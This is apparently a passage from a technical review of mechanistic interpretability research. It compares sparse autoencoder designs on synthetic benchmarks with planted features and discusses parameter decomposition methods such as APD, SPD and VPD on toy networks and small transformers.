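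A BatchTopK SAE also showed absorption, even though it has no sparsity penalty. In that test, an average of 2.14 of the 12 planted features were active per input, but the SAE could use an average of only two latents per input, which was enough for the merged dictionary's 1.90. The test therefore does not show whether a BatchTopK SAE would still absorb the parent if it could use enough latents.

### Feature hedging

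Absorption occurs when an SAE has one latent for the parent feature and another for the child. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied SAEs with too few latents. They planted two perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with a single latent. When the features fired independently, the latent matched the more frequent one. When the rarer feature was a child of the other, the latent pointed mostly along the parent but partly along the child. When the features were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative component of the rarer one.

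The reconstruction error explains this. Take the same frequencies as before, with the parent alone on 30% of inputs and both features on 10%. A latent that points exactly at the parent misses the child whenever it is active, so the average squared error is 0.1. If the latent tilts towards the child by an angle θ, and the encoder uses the same direction, the error becomes:

0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

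This has a minimum of 0.070 at about 17 degrees. The tilted latent reconstructs the parent slightly less well on its own but makes up for this by capturing some of the child.

Some scores would not detect this. The tilted latent has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the parent, which passes a cut-off of 0.9, and it fires exactly when the parent is active, so its F1 score is 1. But using it to strengthen the parent in a network would also add some of the child.

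A stronger sparsity penalty does not solve the problem for parent and child features, because the tilt does not make the latent fire more often. A stronger penalty did help when the features were positively correlated but the rarer one could also fire alone. With two latents, the SAE recovered both positively and negatively correlated features perfectly, so the shortage of latents caused the problem. Sharkey and colleagues usually gave their dictionaries at least one latent per feature, which may be why the correlations they planted did little harm.

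When the features are a parent and child, however, adding a second latent replaces hedging with absorption. Matryoshka SAEs have the same trade-off within one dictionary. Their nested design reduces absorption, but the first few latents act as a very narrow SAE and hedge. Chanin and colleagues found that hedging and absorption push the parent's encoder in opposite directions and can cancel out. With three equally frequent children, giving the narrow part of the SAE a quarter of the usual weight in the loss produced a nearly perfect dictionary. When the children had different frequencies, no single weight removed both errors.

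### Features that go wrong because of L0

An SAE can have a latent for every feature and still be unable to activate enough of them at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) planted five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One feature was positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features.

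The researchers then started another SAE at the correct dictionary and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away from that dictionary, and the latents for the other four features each took on some of the shared feature. When the correlations were negative, the latents took on a negative amount of the shared feature, and when there was no correlation, they did not mix features.

A larger test had 50 features in 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11. The SAE learned the features exactly when its L0 was also 11. At an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct. At an L0 of 5, every latent was affected.

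Like hedging, mixing lets the SAE capture part of what it would otherwise leave out. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true directions. Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and on that plot the correct dictionary would look worse.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that, for two perpendicular features and an SAE that can use only one latent per input, the true dictionary is not optimal if the features ever occur together. This explains why mixing can help, but the case is too simple to explain the experiments fully. The proof implies that even uncorrelated features should mix, but they did not in the test with five features.

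Raising L0 later in training may not correct latents learned while it was too low. Many latents remained wrong when L0 started at 2 and gradually rose to 11, but the SAE recovered the features when L0 started at 20 and was lowered to 11. The best L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary. With only 25 latents for the 50 features, it was near 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most frequent features, and some hedging remained even at that value.

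### How often the failures occur

These tests prove that each failure can happen and show what causes it. They cannot show how often it happens in a language model, because the experimenter chose the frequencies and correlations. Estimating that rate requires indirect measurements on real SAEs.

Chanin and colleagues studied absorption using the first letters of words, which are easy to label. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, one latent detected words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81 but did not fire on "short". A latent specific to "short" fired instead. It contained some of the "starts with S" direction, and removing that part eliminated most of the latent's effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably undercounts absorption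 because it ignores partial cases.

Chanin and colleagues tested for hedging by adding 64 latents to trained SAEs and measuring how far the old latents moved along the new directions. Narrow SAEs changed most, but even SAEs with 65,536 latents changed more than expected by chance.

The evidence on L0 is less direct. In the planted tests, the decoder directions were least similar to one another at the true L0. On Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that this similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and that small groups of latents detected labelled properties best at around the same L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so they think most are too sparse. They warn that the similarity measure is better at ruling out values that are clearly too low than at finding the best one.

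## Large synthetic benchmarks with thousands of planted features

Small tests isolate one failure at a time. A language model presumably has many thousands of features, some very rare and many correlated, so several failures could occur together. In 2026, two groups each planted thousands of features at once and compared popular SAE designs. Their rankings differed greatly, with Matryoshka first in one study and last in one run of the other.

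### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues thought earlier tests were too easy because they usually had only about twice as many features as dimensions. SAEs for language models often have 32 or more latents per dimension, so they planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. The feature directions were random. Each feature fired independently, usually with a value close to 1, and an average of 20 were active per input. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so neither a narrow dictionary nor a wrong L0 could explain a failure.

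In the first experiment, every feature was active on 0.625% of inputs. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. The BatchTopK SAE had a latent with cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features, and the JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none. These three SAEs still explained about 67% of the variance.

The space is so crowded that an SAE can explain much of an activation without having learned any true feature. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest one to any given activation typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with it, which explains 12% of its squared length, and the SAE can combine 20 such directions.

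The gap between TopK and BatchTopK is surprising. The number of active features varied between inputs, usually from 11 to 29, so BatchTopK's flexible number of latents should have suited the data better than TopK's fixed 20. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter rule gives training fewer ways to settle on a wrong dictionary, but they did not test this.

In the second experiment, mentioned earlier, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The features' firing rates ranged from about 1 in 16 inputs to 1 in 316,000, and almost all the features that the other three SAEs recovered were among the most frequent. Matryoshka found slightly more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most frequent ones.

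These percentages count a feature that fires once in 300,000 inputs as much as one that fires constantly. If each SAE had recovered exactly the most frequent features, TopK's 43% would account for about 99% of all firings, while the 7 to 9% recovered by the other three would account for 50 to 59%.

In the first version of their abstract, Korznikov and colleagues wrote that SAEs recover only 9% of true features, and concluded that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. In the revised abstract, they limited the low recovery to three of the four SAE designs and concluded that current metrics can't certify a meaningful decomposition. The revised claim fits the synthetic results better, because TopK was a clear exception to the low recovery.

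### How SynthSAEBench generates an activation

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to generate planted data with more of the structure that researchers expect in language models. Users can set the number of features, their frequencies and the relationships between them. A standard version with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions lets different groups compare results.

The generator draws a random unit vector as each feature's direction, then adjusts the directions slightly to reduce their overlap. In the standard version, the absolute cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour averages about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

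Feature firing rates follow a Zipfian distribution, in which a few features are common and most are rare. The rate of the feature with rank i is proportional to 1/√i, rescaled to run from 40% down to 0.05%.

**Correlated firing.** To decide which features fire, the generator uses a method called a Gaussian copula. It draws a number gᵢ for each feature from a normal distribution, and the feature fires if the number is above a threshold:

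feature i fires if gᵢ > τᵢ, where τᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the feature's firing rate and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the normal curve. A feature that fires 10% of the time has a threshold of 1.28, because 10% of normal draws exceed that value. If the draws for two features are correlated, the features tend to fire together, but each keeps its own rate.

A full table of correlations for 16,384 features would have about 268 million entries. The generator avoids using such a table by adding 25 shared random factors to the draws, with different weights for each feature. In the standard version, the shared factors supply about a quarter of the variance of each draw, so the correlation between the draws for two features is typically about 0.05, positive or negative.

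When a feature fires, its size is drawn from a rectified Gaussian, a normal distribution with negative values set to zero. The mean falls from 5 for the most frequent features to 4 for the rarest, and the standard deviation is typically around 0.5.

The generator places 10,880 of the features in 128 trees. Each tree has one root with four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. The generator sets a child's value to zero if its parent is inactive. If several children of the same parent are active, it keeps one at random and sets the others to zero. This imitates categories such as "dog" and "bird", which are both animals but can't describe the same animal. Finally, the generator scales the child's value with its parent's.

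These rules would make children much rarer than intended, so the generator first raises their firing rates. Suppose a parent fires on 10% of inputs and each of its four children should fire on 2%, which is 20% of the inputs where the parent is active. The generator raises this 20% to 32%, because the random choice sometimes keeps a sibling instead. After that choice, each child fires on about 1.97% of all inputs.

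The activation is the sum of the active features' directions, scaled by their values, plus a small constant offset. On average, 34 features are active.

### Scores on the standard version

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs with 4,096 latents each, at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random starting points per setting. Each SAE saw 200 million activations, which took 15 to 20 minutes on one GPU. The 4,096 most frequent features supply about 25 of the 34 active features, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* assumes that SAEs of this size learn roughly those features. The results Chanin and Garriga-Alonso published for an L0 of 25 are:

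| | F1 | MCC | Uniqueness | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.879 | 0.793 | 0.999 | 0.779 |
| JumpReLU | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.989 | 0.795 |
| BatchTopK | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.984 | 0.792 |
| L1 | 0.556 | 0.604 | 0.898 | 0.765 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.446 | 0.693 | 0.828 | 0.835 |

Matryoshka had the best latents by every measure, but its reconstruction of the activations was worse than all but the L1 SAE's. Matching Pursuit reconstructed the activations best but had the lowest F1 score. Its uniqueness was lower than the 0.88 that random latents would get, so many of its latents were near duplicates. The differences are reliable for this generator, because the scores barely changed between starting points.

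Matryoshka's lower explained variance may not be a weakness. By a rough estimate from the features' firing rates and sizes, an SAE that perfectly detected the 4,096 most frequent features, and had no latents for the rest, would explain about three quarters of the variance. Matryoshka explained 78%, which is close to this figure. Matching Pursuit explained 84%, so it was also capturing activity from features it could not represent separately.

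Matryoshka's lead also depends on L0. At an L0 of 20, its lead in F1 was much smaller, with a score of 0.860 compared with 0.824 for JumpReLU and 0.818 for BatchTopK. Its MCC fell to 0.746, slightly below BatchTopK's 0.753. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the better F1 scores of some designs at this L0 to absorption. An SAE that merges parent features into their children needs fewer active latents, so an L0 equal to the true number of active features is too high for it.

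At very low L0, many Matryoshka latents almost never fired. Raising L0 improved recall but reduced precision for all designs.

### How far the scores can rise

For comparison, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used labels to train a linear probe for each of the 4,096 most frequent features. The probes had an average F1 score of 0.974, compared with Matryoshka's 0.88, which shows that the activations contain the information needed to detect the features. But the comparison favours the probes, because they also used labels to choose the best threshold for each probe, while they counted an SAE latent as firing whenever its value was above zero.

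A simple encoder unavoidably loses some accuracy. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* for a model in which features fire independently and the activations contain some noise. If a feature's direction partly overlaps another's, no single weighted sum of the activation gives the exact probability that the feature is present, because evidence for one feature can make another less likely. However, the probes also use a single weighted sum, so their score of 0.974 suggests that this limit reduces accuracy only slightly on SynthSAEBench.

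SAEs have since matched the probes. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (Chanin, 2026) describes how SynthSAEBench's lead author asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to raise the benchmark scores. Claude repeatedly proposed a change, trained an SAE and wrote up the result, with occasional suggestions from Chanin. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84.

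Claude started from the Matryoshka design and made several changes. Training began with a high L0 that was gradually lowered, which had also worked in the small tests. Claude also sorted the latents by how often they fired, so that the most frequent ones were always at the front of the dictionary, and adapted an encoder from a 2010 paper. After the usual encoding, the SAE computes its reconstruction error and uses it to correct the latents once.

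The new MCC is close to what a dictionary of this size can reach. Chanin gave a decoder with 4,096 latents the true feature values, so that its firing was perfect, and trained only its directions, which resulted in an MCC of about 0.87. The directions were still wrong because the decoder could reduce its error by including parts of features that had no latent, as in the hedging experiments. Better encoding alone therefore can't bring MCC to 1 when an SAE has too few latents and trains on reconstruction error.

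Chanin suspects that Claude partly tuned the SAE to this particular generator, because it used the benchmark scores to choose its changes. A second synthetic model with different settings would test this. A commenter on the post reported an F1 of 0.989 with a different method, which turns off any latent whose removal would do little or no harm to the reconstruction. These results show that unsupervised training can score above 0.88 on this data, but they don't yet show that either SAE is better in general.

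### Matching Pursuit and overlapping features

To find out why Matching Pursuit reconstructs so well with such poor latents, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the 16,384 features but reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which raised the average overlap between nearest neighbours from about 0.10 to 0.25. As the overlap grew, Matching Pursuit explained more of the variance but its MCC and F1 fell, while the other designs explained less of the variance.

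After Matching Pursuit has chosen and subtracted a few latents, the remainder is a mixture of features it has not yet captured and errors from earlier choices. In a crowded space, some decoder direction will fit almost any remainder fairly well by chance. Matching Pursuit picks that direction whether or not the corresponding feature is present, and training then adjusts the dictionary to improve these fits.

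Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest this may explain why it has been hard to beat the simple encoder with more powerful ones. Chanin saw the same pattern in follow-up work with Claude. A single correction step improved the latents, but more than three increased explained variance while making the latents track the features less well.

However, more computation in the encoder does not always have this effect. Vafaii and colleagues, including Chanin, developed BeFOND, a method with no trained encoder. For each activation, it repeatedly updates its estimate of which features are present, and latents with overlapping directions compete to explain the same part of the activation. On synthetic data, its advantage over ordinary SAEs grew as the features overlapped more. Matching Pursuit's problem may be that it never revises an early choice, while BeFOND can lower its estimate for one feature when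 another explains the activation better.

### Changing one setting at a time

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also changed other settings of the generator, mostly with SAEs at an L0 of 25:

- **Strength of correlations.** Stronger correlations increased explained variance for every design except Matryoshka, which had more dead latents. F1 fell slightly, and the effect on MCC was mixed. This fits the earlier finding that SAEs can reduce their error by mixing correlated features.
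- **Number of shared factors.** Using between 1 and 100 factors made almost no difference.
- **Firing rates.** The researchers lowered all the rates together and reduced the SAEs' L0 in proportion. Matryoshka still had the best latents and Matching Pursuit the best reconstruction.
- **Depth of the trees.** The order was also the same with trees that had two children per parent and a maximum depth of six.
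- **Variation in size.** The researchers gave every feature the same standard deviation and raised it from 0.5 to 10. This improved MCC but lowered F1 for every design.

A plausible explanation for the last result is that when a feature's value varies a lot, its occasional very large values make its direction easier to learn, but its small values are hard to tell apart from interference. The SAEs would therefore appear to improve if graded only on directions and to get worse if graded only on firing.

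At high variation, the L1 SAE also had the best MCC of the five designs, although it had the worst in the standard version. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not know why. They describe Matryoshka's lead as stable across the changes, but the L1 SAE's result is an exception for MCC. None of their changes removed the trees, gave the SAEs a latent for every feature, or added a plain TopK SAE, so they do not cover the conditions that Korznikov and colleagues tested.

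### Why the two studies disagree about Matryoshka

The two tests differ in many ways at once:

| | 3,200-feature test | SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 100 | 768 |
| Average overlap with nearest neighbour | about 0.36 | about 0.15 |
| Active features per input | 20 | 34 |
| Rarest feature | 1 in 316,000 inputs | 1 in 2,000 inputs |
| Correlations and trees | none | both |
| Latents per feature | 1 | 0.25 |
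| Grades | recovery of all features | MCC and F1 of the latents |
| Best design | TopK | Matryoshka |
| Designs in both | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka |

The trees are the most obvious explanation. The first part of a Matryoshka dictionary has to reconstruct the input on its own, so the design does best when a few general features account for much of the activity, as the parent features in SynthSAEBench do. In the first test by Korznikov and colleagues, all 3,200 features were equally common and unrelated, so no small group of them could reconstruct much. Training would have pushed the first latents strongly toward mixing features. But BatchTopK and JumpReLU, which don't have this constraint, failed on the same data, so the constraint cannot be the whole explanation.

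Korznikov and colleagues then ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench itself and graded them with MMCS, the average cosine between each true feature and its closest latent:

| | MMCS at L0 of 20 | MMCS at L0 of 100 | Explained variance at L0 of 20 | Explained variance at L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 | 0.897 | 0.947 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 | 0.844 | 0.889 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 | 0.799 | 0.891 |
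| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 | 0.773 | 0.840 |

Matryoshka came last even though the data had trees. A difference between the generators therefore can't fully explain the disagreement.

Part of the difference between the two studies' results comes from the choice of L0 and score. At an L0 of 20, Matryoshka scored slightly below BatchTopK on directions in both studies. Its clear advantage at that L0 in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's study was in F1, which Korznikov and colleagues did not measure. The other L0 that Korznikov and colleagues used, 100, is about three times the true number of active features and far outside the range that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried.

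Dictionary size also affects the scores. If MMCS averages over all 16,384 features, a 4,096-latent SAE with Matryoshka's MCC of 0.79 would score only about 0.31, because most features would have no latent. Korznikov and colleagues found almost exactly that score for Matryoshka at an L0 of 20. A low MMCS and a fairly high MCC could therefore describe equally good dictionaries.

But TopK's scores do not fit a dictionary of that size. Even if each of 4,096 latents pointed midway between four features, it would have a cosine of only about 0.5 with each, so an MMCS of 0.825 seems unachievable. Korznikov and colleagues say they kept the hyperparameters from their own test, but do not give the number of latents for this run. If all four SAEs had many more than 4,096 latents, BatchTopK and Matryoshka gained almost nothing from the extra ones at an L0 of 20, which would suggest a problem with how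 those two were trained.

The 3,200-feature test is also much more crowded, which makes it harder to detect which features are active. If each activation were projected onto the true feature directions, interference would make roughly 50 inactive features score higher than a typical active one, by a rough estimate. On SynthSAEBench, usually none would. A simple encoder can therefore do well on SynthSAEBench but would struggle on the 3,200-feature test even with perfect directions. TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions in the 3,200-feature test, but Korznikov and colleagues did not grade how well it detected which features were active, and it may have been much less accurate at that.

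Three designs failed on simple, independent features, and Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder. Correlations and hierarchies among features do add difficulty, but features in realistic data may also overlap less. At their ratio of 32 features per dimension, the average overlap is 0.36 in 100 dimensions but would be only about 0.09 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, so their test had more interference than the same ratio would cause in a language model of that size.

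### Whether training settings explain the failures

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adapted their training to each design. For BatchTopK and Matryoshka, they added a loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active latents miss. They found that the usual version of this loss suited Matryoshka poorly, because Matryoshka's first latents leave a much larger error than the full dictionary does. A version that used the separate error of each part of the dictionary gave better scores and fewer dead latents, especially at low L0. They also tuned JumpReLU's starting thresholds for synthetic data.

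Korznikov and colleagues do not report the learning rate or the number of training samples for their synthetic experiments, so readers can't tell whether BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka had converged. A plateau in explained variance would not show that they had, because an SAE's decoder directions can keep changing after its reconstruction stops improving. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Liu, 2026), SAEs trained on a small transformer for modular arithmetic stopped improving their reconstruction by epoch 20, but agreement between the decoder directions of TopK SAEs with different starting points kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. Higher agreement does not necessarily mean that the directions were more correct.

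Korznikov and colleagues observed something similar in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. After 5% of training, it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its decoder directions were still close to their random starting points. They took this as a sign that SAEs can reconstruct activations without learning real features. One would also expect this result if the features simply took longer to learn.

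Short training is most likely to hurt rare features, because they appear in few training samples. Even with 200 million samples, the rarest features in the unequal test by Korznikov and colleagues would appear only about 630 times each, compared with 100,000 times for the rarest in SynthSAEBench. Vafaii and colleagues show that ordinary training learns rare features more slowly, and prove that their method's update rule gives rare and common features the same learning rate near the solution. On SynthSAEBench, BeFOND learned more accurate directions than ordinary SAEs from substantially fewer samples and detected rare features with few errors.

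Short training could thus explain many of the missing features in the unequal test, but it is a less plausible explanation for the equal test, where every feature was active on one input in 160 and TopK recovered almost all of them. If all four designs had the same amount of training, short training could explain the other three designs' results only if they need much more training than TopK. Training BatchTopK and Matryoshka on the 3,200 features with the SynthSAEBench recipe would show whether they do.

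Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's strong recovery to their simplified set-up, because on language models its margin over partly random SAEs was no larger than that of other designs. But TopK also led when they ran SynthSAEBench, which includes correlated features and feature hierarchies. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK, so Matryoshka's first place in their study does not show that it would beat TopK under their training set-up.

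The clearest evidence that a ranking depends on the generator comes from within SynthSAEBench, where increasing the variation in feature sizes moved the L1 SAE from last place to first on MCC, with the same training recipe and metric. Someone choosing an SAE for a language model would therefore need to know which settings resemble that model, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features, level of correlation or depth of hierarchy. Chanin next plans to build a set of synthetic models with different properties, which would at least show which designs do well across many of them.

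## Networks whose mechanisms are known

Planted features are vectors that no network uses. When researchers know how a working network computes its output, they can also remove or swap a part and check whether the output changes as it should. The networks that allow this range from toy networks with five inputs to a language model trained on children's stories. The ground truth usually becomes less certain as the networks become more realistic.

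### The toy model of superposition as a test bed

The small networks in which Elhage and colleagues observed superposition compute:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The input x is a list of feature values, most of them zero. The matrix W compresses these values into fewer dimensions, Wᵀ expands them again, and the offset b and the ReLU remove most of the interference between features. Training brings the output x̂ closer to x.

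The experimenter chooses the features, but training determines their directions. After training, each column of W is the direction of the corresponding feature. Researchers can therefore train an SAE on the hidden activations Wx and grade it against the columns of W, as Bal did.

The columns also suggest what the network's mechanisms are. If only feature 3 is active, setting every column except that feature's to zero leaves the output almost unchanged. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) therefore treated each mechanism as a matrix that keeps one column and has zeros everywhere else. They called these matrices "reasonable candidates" for the ground truth.

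### Splitting weights instead of activations

Braun and colleagues used this answer key to grade attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which splits a network's weights. The weights form one long list of numbers. APD looks for several lists of the same length, called components, with three properties:

- Faithfulness: the components add up to the network's weights.
- Minimality: on any one input, a few components are enough to reproduce the network's output.
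- Simplicity: each component uses as few layers, and as few directions within them, as possible.

The single-column matrices have all three properties. They add up to W, and only those for active features matter on a given input. Each has rank one, so it reads along one direction and writes along one direction. Standard matrix factorisations cannot find them. Singular value decomposition, for example, gives at most two components for a network with two hidden dimensions, even if the network stores five features.

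At each training step, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then runs the network with only the most influential components and adjusts them to bring the output closer to the original network's output. Other loss terms push the components to add up to the original weights and penalise complicated ones. The experimenter has to choose how many components stay active, which is difficult if the true number is unknown.

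Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, introduced a successor, SPD, that does not need this number. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents. For every input, a small trained function gives each subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by:

m = g + (1 − g)r

Here r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays at full strength, while one with g = 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. Training penalises high values of g but also requires the output to stay the same whatever the random strengths. A subcomponent therefore counts as unimportant only if removing it, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged in many combinations with the others.

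Both methods were graded on two versions of the toy network, one with five features in two dimensions and one with 40 in ten. For each column of W, the researchers found the component with the most similar column, then compared the directions and lengths:

| | APD: cosine | APD: length ratio | SPD: cosine | SPD: length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
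| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 features, with identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 features, with identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

By a rough estimate, random directions would average a cosine of about 0.8 in two dimensions and 0.65 in ten, so both methods did far better than chance. But APD's components were 7 to 11% too short. They still added up to W, so the missing part of each mechanism must have been spread over other components. Grading only the direction of the components would have missed this.

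Braun and colleagues suspected that APD's simplicity penalty caused the shrinkage, much as the L1 penalty shrinks an SAE's latents. SPD penalises the importance values instead of the size of the weights, so its penalty does not push the weights to shrink.

For the last two rows of the table, Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an identity matrix, which passes the hidden activations on unchanged. The network uses all of this matrix on nearly every input. The five-feature version should therefore have seven subcomponents, five for W and two for the identity matrix, and SPD found exactly these. An SAE or a similar method could split such a layer into ever narrower latents. SPD is penalized for this kind of splitting because its subcomponents have to add up to the original weights.

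### A toy network with a doubtful answer key

Braun and colleagues also tested APD on the 50-neuron, 100-input network described earlier. Its target for each input x is x + ReLU(x). They expected one mechanism per input, and APD found components that matched this expectation.

They then tested whether the components performed the right functions by removing half of them at a time. The error rose only slightly when they kept the components for the active inputs, but rose a lot when they removed those components. Some components also did part of the computation for a second input, so removing them caused errors when that input was active. This sharing was more common in a version of the network with its neurons spread over two layers.

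However, the network may not have the mechanisms that Braun and colleagues expected, because its advantage came from the unintended linear term in its target. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues (2025) found that this term arises because the network represents its inputs as random directions in 1,000 dimensions. These directions overlap slightly, so each input leaks into the outputs for the others, and the neurons can reduce the error by cancelling some of this leakage.

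Any matrix with 100 inputs can be split into 100 columns, one per input, whether the network's neurons compute separate ReLUs or mostly cancel leakage. The match with APD's components therefore does not show what the network computes.

Bushnaq and colleagues had no certain ground truth for the network's output matrix, because they did not know at the outset whether it contained one mechanism per input or a single mechanism that writes out the results of all the neurons. APD had split the matrix into about 100 components. SPD found 50 subcomponents that were active together on every input, which the researchers interpreted as a single mechanism. They concluded that APD's split was wrong, probably because APD had kept the wrong number of components active.

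They had some evidence for this, since SPD matched the network's weights more closely and its parts mixed fewer inputs. But they were now using a decomposition to choose the ground truth, which could therefore no longer independently test that decomposition. The result also depended on the strength of the penalty on importance. When the penalty was too strong, SPD split the output matrix into roughly one part per input as well, although its reconstruction error then rose.

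SPD also handled a network with its neurons spread over three layers, which had been too difficult for APD. SPD's results on the deeper networks varied with the random starting point.

### Parameter decomposition in transformers

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) extended SPD to transformers, the type of network used in most language models. Transformers contain attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately.

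The first network had two attention layers with one head each. Its input was a sequence of random tokens in which a special token appeared twice, once at a random place and once at the end. The network had to predict the token that followed the special token's first appearance. To do this, the first head can mark that token, and the second head can then find the marked token and copy it to the end.

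An attention head's query and key matrices determine which positions it attends to, and its value matrix determines what it copies from them. SPD found one subcomponent in each of these matrices except the second head's value matrix, where it found 11. The larger number is plausible because that matrix has to carry the identity of one of 128 possible tokens.

The decomposed network's output was almost identical to the original's, but the first head's attention pattern differed noticeably. Christensen and Smith acknowledge that ground truth is difficult to establish even for toy transformers.

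They then decomposed GPT-2 Small on only two sentences, which state that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and Tiger Woods plays golf. The mechanisms the model uses to recall these facts aren't known, so they tested the subcomponents by removing them. Removing those specific to one athlete made the model much less likely to predict that athlete's sport, but had little effect on the other sentence.

Such a narrow set of inputs leaves much of the decomposition undetermined. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, explain that two sentences produce activations in only a few directions, so the subcomponents can do anything in the others. They decomposed a 12-layer language model on two lines of Python code and found that removing any subcomponent disrupted the model on unrelated text.

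Their own method avoids this by also training on ordinary text, where an extra component can perform any computation that the chosen inputs don't need. When they applied it to three inputs of the 100-input toy network, it found exactly three mechanisms.

### What replaces the answer key in a language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a whole four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their method, VPD, resembles SPD but also searches for the combinations of subcomponents whose removal does the most damage. It found about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at each position in a text.

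They argue that components with the required properties are strong candidates for the model's true mechanisms, but add that this assumes such mechanisms exist in real networks. Instead of comparing the components with known mechanisms, they used several other tests.

A decomposition could reproduce every output but explain nothing if it invented a separate component for each training input and marked only that component as important for that input. To rule this out, a test can remove many different combinations of the unimportant components and require the output to stay the same each time. The decomposition would fail because the other invented components would interfere whenever some of them were left on.

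VPD only partly passed this test. With random removals, the decomposed model predicted text about as well as the original had after 27% of its training compute. With only the important subcomponents left on, that figure fell to between 8 and 12%.

The predictions got much worse when a search chose the most damaging removals. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the change with KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical to the original network's. It was 0.83 after 20 search steps but 25 after 160, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents matter a great deal. They do not think a decomposition should withstand every such search, because the search can exploit interference that almost never matters in practice. But they do not know how much robustness is enough, so the test has no clear pass mark.

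The number of subcomponents VPD used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the number available increased eightfold. By contrast, the number of latents used by transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs, grew roughly in line with dictionary size. VPD's stable count suggests that it does not keep splitting the same mechanism into smaller parts, but the parts it finds could still be wrong.

The researchers edited one subcomponent that was active on emoticons so that the model would complete them with the letter "o". The edit worked, but they had picked an easy case, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects.

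Vigouroux and Sharkey made a more demanding edit to their 12-layer model, which completed "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". They chose two pairs of subcomponents that seemed to store these associations and swapped their output directions. The model then gave the opposite completions, with little change on other text. The decomposition had not been trained to allow such swaps, so this is good evidence that these few subcomponents store the associations.

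Vigouroux and Sharkey report that two full decompositions of the four-layer model, run from different random starting points, had average best-match cosines of 0.48 for their writing directions and 0.51 for their reading directions. These are much lower than SPD's cosine of 1.000 with the known mechanisms of the toy networks. Both decompositions could still be correct, because a mechanism with more than one dimension can be split into rank-one parts in many ways. For example, two correct decompositions of the identity matrix could have quite different subcomponents.

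### Compiled transformers

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that turns short programs, such as one that sorts a list, into the weights of a transformer. The experimenter does not have to infer the network's mechanism, because they know every variable in the program they wrote, where the network stores it, and which layer computes it.

Compiled networks are much simpler in structure than trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable has its own entries in the activation vector, so there is no superposition for an SAE to undo. Lindner and colleagues therefore recommend treating success on compiled networks as a minimum bar. They also point out that failure could be misleading, because a method might rely on properties that only trained networks have.

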